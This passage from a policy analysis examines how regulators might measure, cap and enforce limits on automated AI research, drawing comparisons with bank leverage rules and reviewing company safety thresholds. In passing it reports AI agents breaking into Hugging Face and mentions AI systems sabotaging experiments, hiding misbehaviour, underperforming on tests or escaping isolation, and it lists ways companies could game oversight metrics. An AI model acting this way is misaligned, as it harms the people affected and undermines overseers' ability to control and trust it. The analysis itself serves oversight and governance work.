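Opponents see no clear point at which ordinary software becomes automated research. Toner and colleagues report that some observers consider using AI tools in research comparable to using spreadsheets or modern programming languages. One researcher in the interviews expected gradual change rather than a moment when self-improvement suddenly starts working. Another warned that the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the danger people fear. A third thought that AI might reach a threshold without causing major problems, in which case the rule would have held back useful work needlessly.

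The lack of a clear boundary is the weaker objection to limiting AI research automation, since regulators set leverage limits even though nothing special happens between a leverage of 24 and one of 26. They could do so because they had a quantity to limit and good reason to think that more of it made losses worse. For AI research automation, it is unsettled which quantity to limit, and the link to harm depends on which safeguards keep up.

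The risk depends less on whether r is above 1 than on how fast research goes compared with the work of protecting against its results, and on whether people can still supervise it. In the safeguard example, research that is a third faster is enough to remove the lead, and that could happen with r well below 1. A value slightly above 1 might take years to have the same effect.

The evidence is good enough to justify reporting automation as a separate category, which would be a relatively small burden if the fears turned out to be exaggerated. Many of the researchers who doubted fixed thresholds also preferred reporting, and it drew the most interest at Toner and colleagues' workshop, which reached no strong policy recommendations. Chan and colleagues go further and want governments to prepare ways of limiting the pace. They also cite the OCC as a model for auditors inside AI companies, but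 that compares automation oversight to bank supervision, not to leverage limits. The case for a binding cap is weaker than the case for a leverage ratio was in 2010, when regulators had just seen the damage highly leveraged banks could do. Better reporting could provide some of the missing evidence, for instance by showing how companies divide their research spending between people, experiments and AI labour, which researchers need to know to estimate r properly.

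## What a limit on AI research automation could measure

A bank supervisor can calculate leverage from a bank's accounts. AI companies keep no comparable accounts of their research, so anyone who wants to cap research automation must first find something to measure. The simplest idea is to copy the leverage ratio.

### A leverage ratio for research

If human work takes the place of equity, research leverage is total research output divided by the part that people produce. If AI produces a fraction a of the output, research leverage is 1/(1 − a). This ratio is inferred from the comparison with banks and is not an established measure.

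| Share of research done by AI | Research leverage |
|---|---|
| 80% | 5 |
| 90% | 10 |
| 95% | 20 |

The ratio is very sensitive to errors in the estimated share when that share is high. If the true share is 80%, an error of up to one percentage point puts the ratio between 4.8 and 5.3. At 95%, the same error puts it between 16.7 and 25. The measure is therefore least reliable for companies near full automation, which a regulator would probably care about most.

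High research leverage doesn't have to mean fast research either. A team that used to finish 100 tasks a month could hand 90 of them to AI, do the other 10 itself and work fewer hours. Its research leverage would be 10, but its output would be the same as before.

The biggest difficulty is that research has no common unit, as assets have in price, so nobody can add up a debugging session and a new training method. Figures from Anthropic show how much a company's research leverage depends on the definition. In May 2026, AI wrote over 80% of the code the company approved, according to Chan and colleagues, which gives a leverage of at least 5. In August, AI completed 26% of research work with only high-level supervision, which gives about 1.35. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) reports that AI at least "collaborates" on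 more than 90% of the work, which gives over 10. Under a cap of 5, the company could be far below the limit or at more than twice the limit.

### Why the share of code misleads

Software can automatically count the share of code that AI writes, but that share mostly measures engineering. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) separates the engineering of a model, which includes writing the code and overseeing the training, from the research. The share of code is weak evidence of who chose the experiments or interpreted the results.

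AI also changes how much code people produce. Suppose a team writes 100 lines a day, and AI adds 900 lines of charts and throwaway scripts that nobody would have written by hand. AI now writes 90% of the code, but the research may be only slightly faster. For this reason, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that engineers whose AI writes 90% of their code are less than twice as productive.

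Even a good measure of productivity would leave the speed of progress uncertain. Anthropic has estimated that doubling overall progress would require a staff productivity gain about ten times as large as the one it observes, or about 40-fold if the observed gain is fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* disputes this and offers a guess that speeding up people's work fivefold would be enough.

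### Metrics that companies could report

*Measuring AI R&D Automation*, by Chan and colleagues, proposes 14 metrics and recommends reading several together because each can mislead on its own. Five of them matter most for a limit on AI research automation.

The capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes to computing. It should rise as AI replaces staff. A company that spends $7 billion on computing, $2 billion on staff and $1 billion on other things has a capital share of 70%. But if the company doubles its computing budget to train a larger model, the share rises to 82%, even if people still do as much of the work as before. Companies could report this figure easily, since they already track research spending for budgets and taxes.

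A more informative measure is how a company divides its compute, or computing power, among training and experiments, AI systems that staff use internally, and AI systems that serve customers. If internal use grows much faster than customer use, the company is probably automating and not just expanding. The hundredfold rise in internal coding at OpenAI is a figure of this kind. More efficient models could hide such a rise, though, because they need less compute for the same work. Companies know these numbers but guard them closely, so outsiders can make only rough estimates from public spending figures.

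Companies could measure how researchers spend their time with software that classifies what is on their screens. A shift from writing code to instructing AI and checking its output would be strong evidence of automation. The software would raise privacy concerns, and it couldn't distinguish careful checking from scrolling.

A company could also survey its staff about AI use in high-stakes decisions, such as starting a large training run or releasing a model. The survey could be part of the existing sign-off and ask whether AI proposed the options and whether people adopted its recommendation with few changes. Staff might understate AI's role to protect their reputations.

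The oversight gap is the difference between how much oversight the research needs and how much it gets. No single number fully measures it. The most direct evidence would be the defect rate in AI-written work, broken down by how thoroughly people reviewed it. If defects become more common while review stays the same, the work needs more oversight than before. Companies can also record when AI systems try to sabotage experiments or hide misbehaviour, and list what AI may do without approval. Automation can also narrow the gap, because AI systems leave detailed logs and can help check each other's work.

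Chan and colleagues suggest that governments collect the most sensitive data confidentially, perhaps publishing only industry totals. They name the capital share, the distribution of compute, AI use in high-stakes decisions and sabotage attempts as good candidates for this. Independent groups could estimate computing use and the number of researchers from public sources. They could also write standard surveys and time-tracking software.

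Most of these metrics record automation that has already happened, and they could miss the most important moment. If AI does everything except choose the direction of research, progress may have to wait for the people who choose it. Automating that choice could remove the bottleneck while barely changing the metrics.

### Mehta's Basel-style scores

Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, borrows directly from the Basel rules and would give every model that a company uses internally three scores.

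Effective compute-at-risk estimates how much damage a misbehaving model could do:

Effective compute-at-risk = C × A × R

C is the computing used to train the model, measured in FLOP, or basic arithmetic operations. A is the model's autonomy, scored from 0 to 1 relative to the most autonomous system seen so far. R is the model's reach, which reflects how many other systems and users it could affect. It is also scored from 0 to 1, relative to the most widely deployed model.

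Weighted red-team hours count the time experts have spent trying to make the model misbehave. Each hour counts for less if the testers depend on the company or have limited access to the model. The alignment robustness score, from 0 to 1, measures how consistently the model follows its safety rules when testers use hostile prompts or give it long tasks.

Mehta works through a hypothetical research agent trained with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP. With an autonomy of 0.70 and a reach of 0.15, it scores 3.15 × 10²⁵. But the company has disclosed only part of what the agent can do, so its autonomy could be as high as 0.85 and its reach as high as 0.25. Mehta uses these upper values, which raise the score to about 6.4 × 10²⁵. The incomplete disclosure therefore moves the agent into the strictest tier, which covers scores above 5 × 10²⁵.

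| Testers | Hours | Independence | Access | Weighted hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company's own team | 1,200 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 360 |
| Outside contractor | 400 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 196 |
| Government institute | 80 | 1.0 | 0.4 | 32 |
| Total | 1,680 | | | 588 |

The strictest tier requires 1,000 weighted hours, so the agent is 412 short. The company's own team would need almost 1,400 more hours to make up the difference, while fully independent testers with full access would need 412. The agent's robustness score of 0.62 is also below the required 0.75, so the company would have to restrict the agent and test it further. These weights and thresholds are illustrative.

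Because the factors multiply, an isolated model scores close to zero however powerful it is. If the company cut the agent's reach to 0.001, the agent's score at an autonomy of 0.70 would fall from 3.15 × 10²⁵ to 2.1 × 10²³, a drop of more than 99%. Mehta therefore sets a minimum reach for highly capable models. If that minimum were 0.05, the isolated agent would score about 1 × 10²⁵.

Zero risk weights cause the same problem in banking, although this comparison is an inference and not Mehta's. Just as the bank could buy government bonds without limit, a company could keep enlarging an isolated model with almost no effect on its score, even though the model might still escape or gain a connection to other systems. The equivalent of the leverage ratio would be a limit on computing that applies regardless of the model's autonomy and reach.

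Effective compute-at-risk has two further weaknesses as a measure of research automation. It leaves out how much research a model does, so it could miss an isolated model that designs its own successor and leaves staff only to read the design and build it. It also scores autonomy relative to the most autonomous system so far, so an agent's score can fall when the agent hasn't changed. If a rival releases a system twice as autonomous as any before it, the agent's autonomy score drops from 0.70 to 0.35 and its compute-at-risk halves.

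Mehta expects companies to game the scores, as banks gamed their risk weights. The Basel Committee eventually decided that a bank's own models can't bring its risk-weighted assets below 72.5% of what the standard calculation gives. Mehta would similarly use standard tables for autonomy and reach, make companies disclose both their own score and the standard one, and let outsiders audit the inputs. But Mehta concedes that AI capability has no accounting identity for an auditor to check, and that estimates built on other estimates could give false assurance.

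### Testing whether staff understand the research

A company could score well on all of these measures while its staff no longer understood what they were building. Bodkin and colleagues propose comprehension audits to test the staff's understanding directly. An auditor picks a piece of work, such as a completed experiment or a change to how a model is trained, and studies the code and records. The auditor then calls in the people responsible at short notice, so that they can't cram, and questions them for perhaps 90 minutes. They may use AI to find and display material but not to answer the questions.

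At least one person in the group has to give an adequate answer about each important aspect of the work. The group needs a thorough understanding of the design, the implementation and the process, and good familiarity with the results. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, since researchers in the field often can't. If the group fails, the company has to hold back any system that depends on the work until the staff can show they understand it.

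The auditors would check a random sample of the company's work. If staff fail to understand a quarter of the work, 17 audits have a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If they fail to understand only 5%, the same chance requires 90 audits. Measuring how common failures are is much harder than finding one. If 4 of 17 audits failed, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from 7% to 50%. A small sample can therefore reveal a problem but can't support a precise cap.

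Bodkin and colleagues also looked for signs of declining attention in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Reviewers' comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level for changes with traceable AI use and to 46% for other changes. If the amount of reviewed code grew as fast as output, reviewers wrote about as many comments as before, or slightly more, but spread them over almost three times as much code. Fewer comments per line could also mean that the code was better, and open-source projects differ from frontier companies' private work.

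Nobody has yet tried comprehension audits at a frontier company. Auditors might go easy on a company that pays them or can cut off their access. The audits also don't measure speed directly, and a company whose staff understood everything could still develop dangerous capabilities sooner. But they might slow research indirectly, because the company couldn't release work faster than its staff could understand it. In that respect, human understanding would limit AI research much as equity limits a bank's assets.

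### How the candidates compare

A good measure is observable, hard to manipulate, related to the harm and comparable across firms. The ratings below are judgements, because no firm has yet faced a limit based on any of these measures.

| Candidate | Observable? | Easiest way to manipulate it | Related to the harm? | Comparable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research leverage | No, research has no unit | Count trivial human work | Weakly | No |
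| Capital share | Yes, from accounts | Book AI services as other costs | Weakly | Fairly |
| Distribution of compute | Yes, with access to usage records | Relabel work or move it elsewhere | Moderately | With standard categories |
| Researchers' time | Only with monitoring software | Record token checks as review | Moderately | Poorly |
| AI use in high-stakes decisions | Mostly from staff reports | Understate AI's role | Strongly, for oversight | Poorly |
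| Oversight gap | Partly, from defects and incidents | Look for fewer defects | Strongly, for oversight | Poorly |
| Effective compute-at-risk | Partly | Argue for low autonomy or reach | Strongly for damage, not for speed | With standard tables |
| Weighted red-team hours | Yes | Repeat easy tests | Indirectly | Fairly |
| Alignment robustness score | Yes, if outsiders run the tests | Train the model on the tests | Moderately | With the same tests |
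| Comprehension audits | Yes, with access to staff | Coach the staff | Strongly for oversight, not for speed | If auditors grade alike |

The share of computing used for internal AI research work is probably the best starting point for limiting the amount of automation. It measures AI labour more directly than spending does and depends less on judgement than Mehta's scores. Large amounts of computing are also hard to hide. But a cap on the share would let the amount of AI labour grow with the company, so a regulator would need to watch the total too. Comprehension audits would cover what this measure misses, much as the leverage ratio and the risk-weighted rule cover each other's weaknesses.

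### Where companies could hide automation

Whatever a limit measures, companies have a reason to move work to where it isn't counted. Suppose AI does 80 of a company's 100 units of research and people do 20, for a research leverage of 5. If the company moves 50 of the AI's units to an affiliate, it reports 30 units by AI and 20 by people, and its research leverage falls to 2.5. The group's leverage is still 5, so supervisors of AI companies would have to measure leverage for the consolidated group, as bank supervisors do.

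Contractors are harder to deal with because they fall outside the group. A company could buy finished experiments from a firm that automates everything and record the bill as an outside service instead of computing. It could also hire contractors to approve AI output they barely read, which would raise the reported human share of the work. A regulator would have to count the automated research a company buys as well as the research it does itself. Otherwise the regulator would see only part of the exposure, as each of Archegos's banks did.

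Regulators would see least of the models that companies use only internally. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) points out that these models don't get the attention of the users, researchers and journalists who may notice problems after a public release. Companies often run internal versions with fewer safeguards and more access, including permission to change code or start training runs. They can also modify these versions continuously, so a list of internal models could soon be out of date. Bodkin and colleagues think a secret research project would struggle to get enough computing power without the company's own management noticing. However, the company itself could still hide a project from the government.

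### What firms must report about internal use

Three sets of rules touch on internal use. The table follows Kwon and Casper's January 2026 interpretation of them. New York's RAISE Act is not yet in force.

| | Covers internal use? | Regular reports | Incident reports | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Yes, explicitly | Quarterly summaries of internal use; yearly review of the company's safety framework | Within 15 days | Doesn't define "extensively", a term that decides when duties apply; no register of developers |
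| New York's RAISE Act | Yes, explicitly | Same as California | Within 72 hours | Same undefined term; registers developers but not their internal models; no whistleblower protection |
| EU AI Act and code of practice | Probably, but lawyers disagree | A general safety framework; detailed model reports only when a model goes on the market | Serious incidents at any stage | Companies judge which changes to a model matter enough for reassessment |

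Under the state laws, regulators receive confidential risk summaries but not the test data behind them, and neither law provides for independent checks. California does protect certain employees who report problems, and their reports may be the best chance of discovering an internal model that a company has left out.

EU law is less clear about internal use. Pistillo (2025) notes in *Internal deployment in the AI Act* that the EU code lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. But the Act exempts systems that companies develop and use solely for scientific research, as well as research and testing before a system reaches the market or enters service. Pistillo finds plausible arguments on both sides about how far these exemptions cover internal use. A company could argue that a system that does only AI research is exactly what the exemptions are meant to cover.

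A quarterly summary under the American laws could describe how a company manages the risks of its internal models without revealing whether those models do 5% or 95% of its research. Regulators could learn much more if companies also had to report in the summaries how much computing power those models use for research, and how that amount has changed since the last quarter.

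## Setting and enforcing a limit on AI research automation

A measure of research automation becomes a limit only when someone sets a level and can make the company act when it reaches that level. A company that only reports how much computing power it uses for automated research each quarter can still double that amount the next quarter. Three leading AI companies have set levels for themselves, in voluntary policies that they interpret and can rewrite.

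### The companies' own thresholds

The table summarises Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the April 2026 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Company | What counts as crossing | What the company should then do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | AI could replace all its researchers and research engineers at up to five times the cost, or AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, and looks set to accelerate further | Log and monitor all critical development work, research stronger security, test the models' alignment, publish risk reports with outside review |
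| OpenAI ("Critical") | A "superhuman research-scientist", or a generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 | Have safeguards that sufficiently reduce the risk during development |
| Google DeepMind (acceleration) | AI use has made AI progress substantially faster than its historical rate | Protect the model from theft at the third of five security levels; make a safety case before risky uses |
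| Google DeepMind (automation) | AI can do all the work of any of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | The same, at the fourth security level |

Anthropic's test for the speed of progress is stricter than it sounds. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a normal year, their combined effect grows ninefold, and doubling that pace means 81-fold growth in a year. Anthropic originally described the test as compressing two years of progress into one, but clarified the wording in April 2026 because readers could also take it to mean doubling researchers' productivity, which would be much easier to reach.

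Anthropic revised the speed threshold again in July. Suppose new ideas become so hard to find that progress would have halved without AI, but AI makes research twice as fast. The overall pace is unchanged, so under the July wording Anthropic has not crossed the threshold. The wording suits a warning about runaway acceleration, but it is a poor limit on automation. By contrast, a bank that doubled its leverage would breach a leverage ratio even if its total assets stayed flat.

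Google DeepMind comes closest to restricting automation itself. It classes automating AI research as a high-risk internal use, and once a model reaches either threshold, the company's governance body must approve a safety case before staff may use the model that way. The company may keep developing the model in the meantime. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the update, objects that the framework still relies on internal judgement, with little accountability to outsiders.

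OpenAI's policy is the vaguest about consequences. According to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, the policy never defines which safeguards would be good enough at the Critical level.

None of these thresholds uses the metrics the companies publish. Bodkin and colleagues note that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has proposed a level at which its automation figures would trigger a limit. The share of Anthropic's research that AI leads could rise from 26% to 60% without any automatic consequence.

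### What happened when Anthropic reached its threshold

On November 10, 2026, Anthropic told investors that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner (2026) reports in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the company based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, it had published an assessment that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though it called this uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts a doubling the company expects as well as one it has observed.

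METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed Anthropic's August risk report with access to confidential company data. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed the early warning threshold.

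Crossing it doesn't necessarily oblige Anthropic to slow down. The policy commits the company to delay in two situations:

- Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It must then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can contain the risk. It must then match their safety, and delay if it has to.

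If several companies are close together and one of them is careless, neither commitment applies, though this is arguably the most dangerous situation. Anthropic argues that if it paused alone, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and it says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too. The argument may well be right, but it makes the limit loosest when competition is most intense, whereas a bank must stay within its leverage cap even if a rival has exceeded its own.

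### Proposals for pacing

In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop the means to "pace" automated AI development. They did not specify what pacing would involve. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, proposes a form of pacing in which the government would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks, and at what level. Companies that exceeded that level would have incentives to move computing power and staff into safety research, defences for society, or products that spread existing AI more widely.

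This would let a company keep earning money from computers that it can't use for the riskiest research. But the company can spend that money on more computers, which is one of the slower feedback loops in AI progress. It would also have a reason to relabel research. For example, work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably makes it both safer and more useful as a researcher.

Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider limiting how much capabilities may increase within a given period. In the earlier example with r at 1.39, the first doubling of software quality takes 4.5 months and each later one takes 76% as long as the one before. A cap at twice today's pace would allow one doubling every 2.25 months.

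The cap would not affect the first three doublings, which take about 10.5 months. The fourth would take 2 months without a cap, so the cap binds from then on, and nine doublings take 24 months instead of 17. If r is 1 or less, progress never speeds up and the cap never binds. People who doubt that AI research will accelerate would therefore give up little by agreeing to the cap. IFP similarly hopes that concrete thresholds would help people with different forecasts compromise.

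A cap on growth restricts progress from any source, including human researchers and larger computers. It therefore resembles a leverage limit less than it resembles the direct control of credit growth that Jordà and colleagues suggested for preventing banking crises. The cap also requires a measure of capability that works over a few months. A company near the cap could postpone its tests or leave an improvement unfinished until the next period.

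Mehta would tighten the rules when progress speeds up across the industry and relax them when it slows. His Capability Surge Index tracks the growth of effective compute-at-risk, his measure of how much damage a misbehaving model could do, across the most important companies. It also tracks how quickly scores on standard tests are rising and whether models have crossed danger thresholds declared beforehand. When the index rises, companies would face stricter requirements, such as more frequent audits and limits on how quickly they deploy models. As with the credit-to-GDP gap for banks, officials would have to respond to the index publicly but would not have to follow it.

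Because compute-at-risk scores autonomy only relative to the most autonomous system so far, the main part of the index would miss it if every company's models became twice as autonomous at once. The danger thresholds and test scores might still detect the change, so a regulator should probably give them more weight than Mehta does.

Bodkin and colleagues mention two further proposals, a cap on the computing power used for capabilities research and a mandatory wait before a company may use a new model for AI research. In the earlier example, with R at 2 and a six-month cycle, the extra progress doubles every six months. A three-month wait would lengthen the feedback loop, so that the extra progress doubled every nine months instead. An auditor could use dated records to check that a company had waited, but the rule would not limit research by models the company already uses.

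### Is a limit worth the delay?

Bank regulators set the benefit of fewer crises against the cost of dearer credit. The equivalent test for AI is whether

reduction in the probability of a catastrophe × harm > yearly benefit of advanced AI × years of delay

The growth cap above causes a delay of 7 months, or 0.58 years. If advanced AI would add 10% to GDP each year, the delay costs 5.8% of one year's GDP. If a catastrophe would cost 200% of a year's GDP, the cap is worthwhile only when it lowers the probability of a catastrophe by at least 2.9 percentage points (5.8% ÷ 200%).

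The next table gives this break-even point under other assumptions. All the inputs are hypothetical. The smallest harm, 60% of GDP, is the cost the earlier calculation used for a banking crisis.

| Yearly benefit of advanced AI | Harm of 60% of GDP | Harm of 200% | Harm of 2,000% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% of GDP | 1.9 points | 0.6 points | 0.06 points |
| 10% of GDP | 9.7 points | 2.9 points | 0.3 points |
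| 30% of GDP | 29 points | 8.8 points | 0.9 points |

The test leaves out the probability that AI research accelerates at all, because without acceleration this cap never binds and so neither delays benefits nor prevents harm. That probability matters only for deciding whether the reporting and checking are worth their cost.

The other inputs are much harder to settle than they were for banks:

- *Reduction in probability.* There are no data, because no country has had a catastrophe of this kind and nobody has tried a cap. The reduction could even be negative if the cap let a more careless developer take the lead.
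- *Harm.* Pandemics and past cyberattacks give some idea of the damage from misuse. Nothing comparable exists for losing control of an AI system.
- *Yearly benefit.* Studies of today's AI tools measure what these tools do for productivity, which may reveal little about much more capable systems. The table also leaves out benefits that GDP barely registers, such as lives saved by earlier medical treatments.
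- *Delay.* This depends on r. Over one of the published ranges, 0.73 to 2.09, the same cap would cause a delay of anywhere from nothing to 14 months.

The highest break-even point in the table is about 500 times the lowest. Recommended leverage ratios for banks differed by a factor of only about seven, and economists had far better data for those. So the calculation can't be used to set the level of a cap, but it does show that disagreements about pacing depend on how much damage people think AI could do and how much they think a cap would help. To favor a cap, someone who thinks AI could do damage worth twenty years of GDP needs to believe only that it helps slightly, while someone who expects at worst the equivalent of a banking crisis needs to believe that it helps a lot.

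Some bank reformers would deliberately set a strict leverage cap, because they think too much equity does little harm. That reasoning is weaker for AI research automation, since a long delay to useful AI could do a lot of harm. It still has some force, because society can get most delayed benefits later but may be unable to undo a catastrophe.

### Starting before anyone knows the number

Regulators could begin by collecting reports, as the Basel Committee did with its 3% test. Each company would calculate every quarter whether a trial cap would have restrained it. Regulators would learn how often the cap would have done so and how companies interpreted the definitions. Reporting alone doesn't slow research automation, so starting this way works only if there is time to enforce a cap afterward.

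Regulators may not have much warning. UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold* describes an earlier filing in which the company admitted that it had not always noticed significant accelerations promptly. In the example with r at 1.39, if a regulator needed three months of data to confirm that the pace had doubled, the pace would have almost tripled by then.

A buffer would help with this. If companies had to accept closer checks once progress reached 1.5 times today's pace, the checks would begin after about 8 months in the example, some two and a half months before the cap binds. A regulator could add further stages:

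| Pace compared with today | Illustrative requirement |
|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Monthly reports and outside checks of the figures |
| 2 times | No increase in computing power for automated research |
| 3 times | Pause of the automated research that poses the greatest risk |

Anthropic's policy already says that it may make sense to add earlier thresholds with milder requirements. Google DeepMind has "alert thresholds" set slightly below its main ones, but if it judges that a model is still far from the main threshold, it may respond by moving the alert threshold. Such a move could sensibly correct a badly placed alert, but someone outside the company should approve it, because Credit Suisse also had seemingly good reasons for raising its limits for Archegos.

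Banks usually get years to adjust to a new limit, and the rule may then stay the same for a decade. Mehta expects AI capabilities to change over weeks to a few quarters, so the first limit should probably have a review date within six months. He also wants laws of this kind to expire unless the legislature renews them. A review every six months would give companies frequent chances to lobby for a looser limit, but a badly set limit could do a lot of damage if it stayed in force for years.

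### Who could enforce a limit

The developer knows the most about its own research and has the strongest reason to interpret a threshold in its own favor. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the company still treated its newest model as High rather than Critical risk for cybersecurity. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Fortune, "If this doesn't cross the line into Critical, OpenAI needs to say much more" (*AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already blown past its own internal red lines*, 2026). Another expert thought the threshold might require a more severe kind of vulnerability, so the dispute was partly about unclear wording. Anthropic's declaration in November is evidence that a developer will sometimes report against its own interest, though Anthropic made it in a filing to investors, who can sue over misleading statements.

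Outside auditors can correct a generous reading only if they can see the evidence. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 drew on outside evaluators for biology, cybersecurity and deliberate underperformance on tests, but not for self-improvement, according to *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*. METR had much better access at Anthropic. Anthropic could redact non-public information from the published review, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so, but METR could not order anyone to stop work. Under the comprehension audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose, a failure would halt the work in question, and repeated failures would suspend a team's right to release anything and force it to withdraw what it had already released.

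Embedded evaluators work inside the company and could notice a change within days instead of waiting for a report. The news agency ANI reported that Anthropic and OpenAI both promised in September 2026 to admit them. The evaluators might come to adopt the company's point of view, as any auditor can, and the company could presumably withdraw a voluntary invitation.

Compute providers, which rent out data centres, could act like margin lenders. A broker can sell a customer's shares without waiting for a court or a regulator, and a data centre operator could stop a customer's computers just as quickly. Chan and colleagues want governments to work with operators and AI companies on ways to pause specific research workloads. The comparison with margin lending is an inference, and its serious weakness is that a broker sells to protect its own money, while a provider loses revenue by shutting off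 a customer. Credit Suisse was reluctant to press Archegos even though the relationship earned it only $16 million a year, and an AI company can be worth billions to its provider.

A provider also can't easily tell research from other work, and if a customer uses several providers, each sees only its own share. Google runs its own data centres, so it would be policing itself. Providers are therefore better suited to carrying out a decision than to making it. The law could require them to report total use and to cut off a workload when a supervisor orders it.

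The remaining option is government supervisors like bank examiners, who have long been able to demand records, question managers and order changes before anything has gone wrong. Chan and colleagues cite Peter Wills's *Regulatory supervision of frontier AI developers* for the idea of embedding supervisors in AI companies, and point to the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants as another model. A small expert staff could cover the few frontier companies, but the SEC's programme for investment banks failed even though it covered only five firms.

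American supervisors of AI would start with even less power than the SEC had. Mehta considers two federal bodies for the job, including the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), and notes that neither has the power to demand reports of AI incidents or enforce rules about them. IFP wants Congress to give CAISI at least $84 million a year, which would pay for expertise. But only a law could give CAISI power over a company's research.

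The most workable arrangement is probably for companies to measure their own research automation, embedded evaluators to check the measurements, a public supervisor to make the decisions, and compute providers to act if a company refuses to comply. This arrangement depends on a law that doesn't yet exist. Until one is passed, a company can drop any limit whenever it wants.

### The record of voluntary limits

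The first version of Anthropic's policy, in 2023, committed the company to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level of capability, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced that pledge with safety goals that it explicitly does not treat as hard commitments, regular risk reports, and the two promises to delay that depend on competitors.

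*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post by someone involved in the change, notes that Anthropic could always revise the policy and had warned that it might drop key commitments if other developers didn't adopt similar ones. So the company broke no promise, but outsiders had less protection than many of them thought. By the tests for the American leverage rules, the change does well on published reasoning but badly on having an end date. The new reports are of some value as a replacement, since METR could use one to question Anthropic's judgement in public.

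Competitors also weaken the other two policies. OpenAI has said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without similar protections (*OpenAI may 'adjust' its safeguards if rivals release 'high-risk' AI*, 2025). Google DeepMind says its recommended security levels will be of limited use unless the whole field adopts them. Each company has a reasonable excuse for loosening its limit when another does, so one careless competitor could undo all three.

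Companies have nevertheless stopped work when something went wrong. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August 2026. Its paper *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the break-in at Hugging Face and to signs that its upcoming Astra model might reach the Critical level for cybersecurity. The Associated Press reported that in late September, after more trouble with its agents, OpenAI paused the training of its most capable models and said it would resume only when it was confident in its additional safeguards.

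These pauses show that a frontier company can halt valuable training at short notice, which makes a staged limit look more practical. They are weaker evidence that companies would respect a limit on automation. OpenAI stopped because of security failures that had publicly embarrassed it, whereas a rise in automated research may look like success until something fails. OpenAI also decided for itself when each pause would start and what would end it.

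On September 29, President Trump and six technology companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press and Forbes, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These could help enforce a limit on research automation, but they don't set one, and nobody can enforce the accord in court.

Anthropic may soon change its policy again. UA.News reports that it is considering an update meant to keep people in control of developing frontier models, and that it doesn't currently expect to be able to let Claude design its successors safely without meaningful human oversight. A firm rule requiring such oversight would limit automation more directly than the present threshold does. It would also be the first real test of whether Anthropic will keep a limit that it has already reached.

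### Favouritism and rivals abroad

Anyone with the power to slow AI research can use it selectively. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let a government hold back every company except a favoured one. Mehta adds that officials might use safety reports to spy on companies' capabilities or to punish companies that had lost political favour. Even honest enforcement could benefit large companies, because they can best afford to comply.

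A fixed formula that applies to every frontier company gives officials less scope for favouritism, and Mehta would let companies challenge decisions in court. But nobody yet has a measure reliable enough to use without judgement. As with the countercyclical buffer, governments would have to choose between a rule that sometimes gives the wrong result and the discretion of officials who can be pressured. The risk of abuse is greatest for powers to stop work, which is another reason to start with reporting requirements.

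A limit in one country may also move the frontier to another. Suppose a cap would make a catastrophe 5 percentage points less likely if every developer obeyed it, but only 1 point less likely if a foreign rival ignored it. With a yearly benefit of 10% of GDP and a harm of 200%, the break-even reduction was 2.9 points. The cap would pass the test in the first case and fail it in the second, although domestic companies would face the same delay in both.

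IFP wants the United States to tighten export controls on chips and the machines that make them, to extend its lead over China and gain more time to deal with the risks. It also recommends that the two countries use their existing dialogue on AI to write joint guidelines and prepare ways to verify compliance. These aims may conflict, since China has little reason to accept a common speed limit that would preserve an American lead.

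Verification is the other obstacle. A bank's foreign supervisor can read its accounts, but a government has no established way to confirm what computers in another country are being used for. IFP therefore proposes sites for testing monitoring hardware and a data centre built so that outsiders can verify its use. Mehta thinks that agreement among the United States, the European Union and one other major power would discourage most companies from moving to escape the rules. That could work for companies that need those markets, much as the European Union once got American investment banks to accept group-wide supervision. It would do little to restrain a government that itself wanted to win the AI race.
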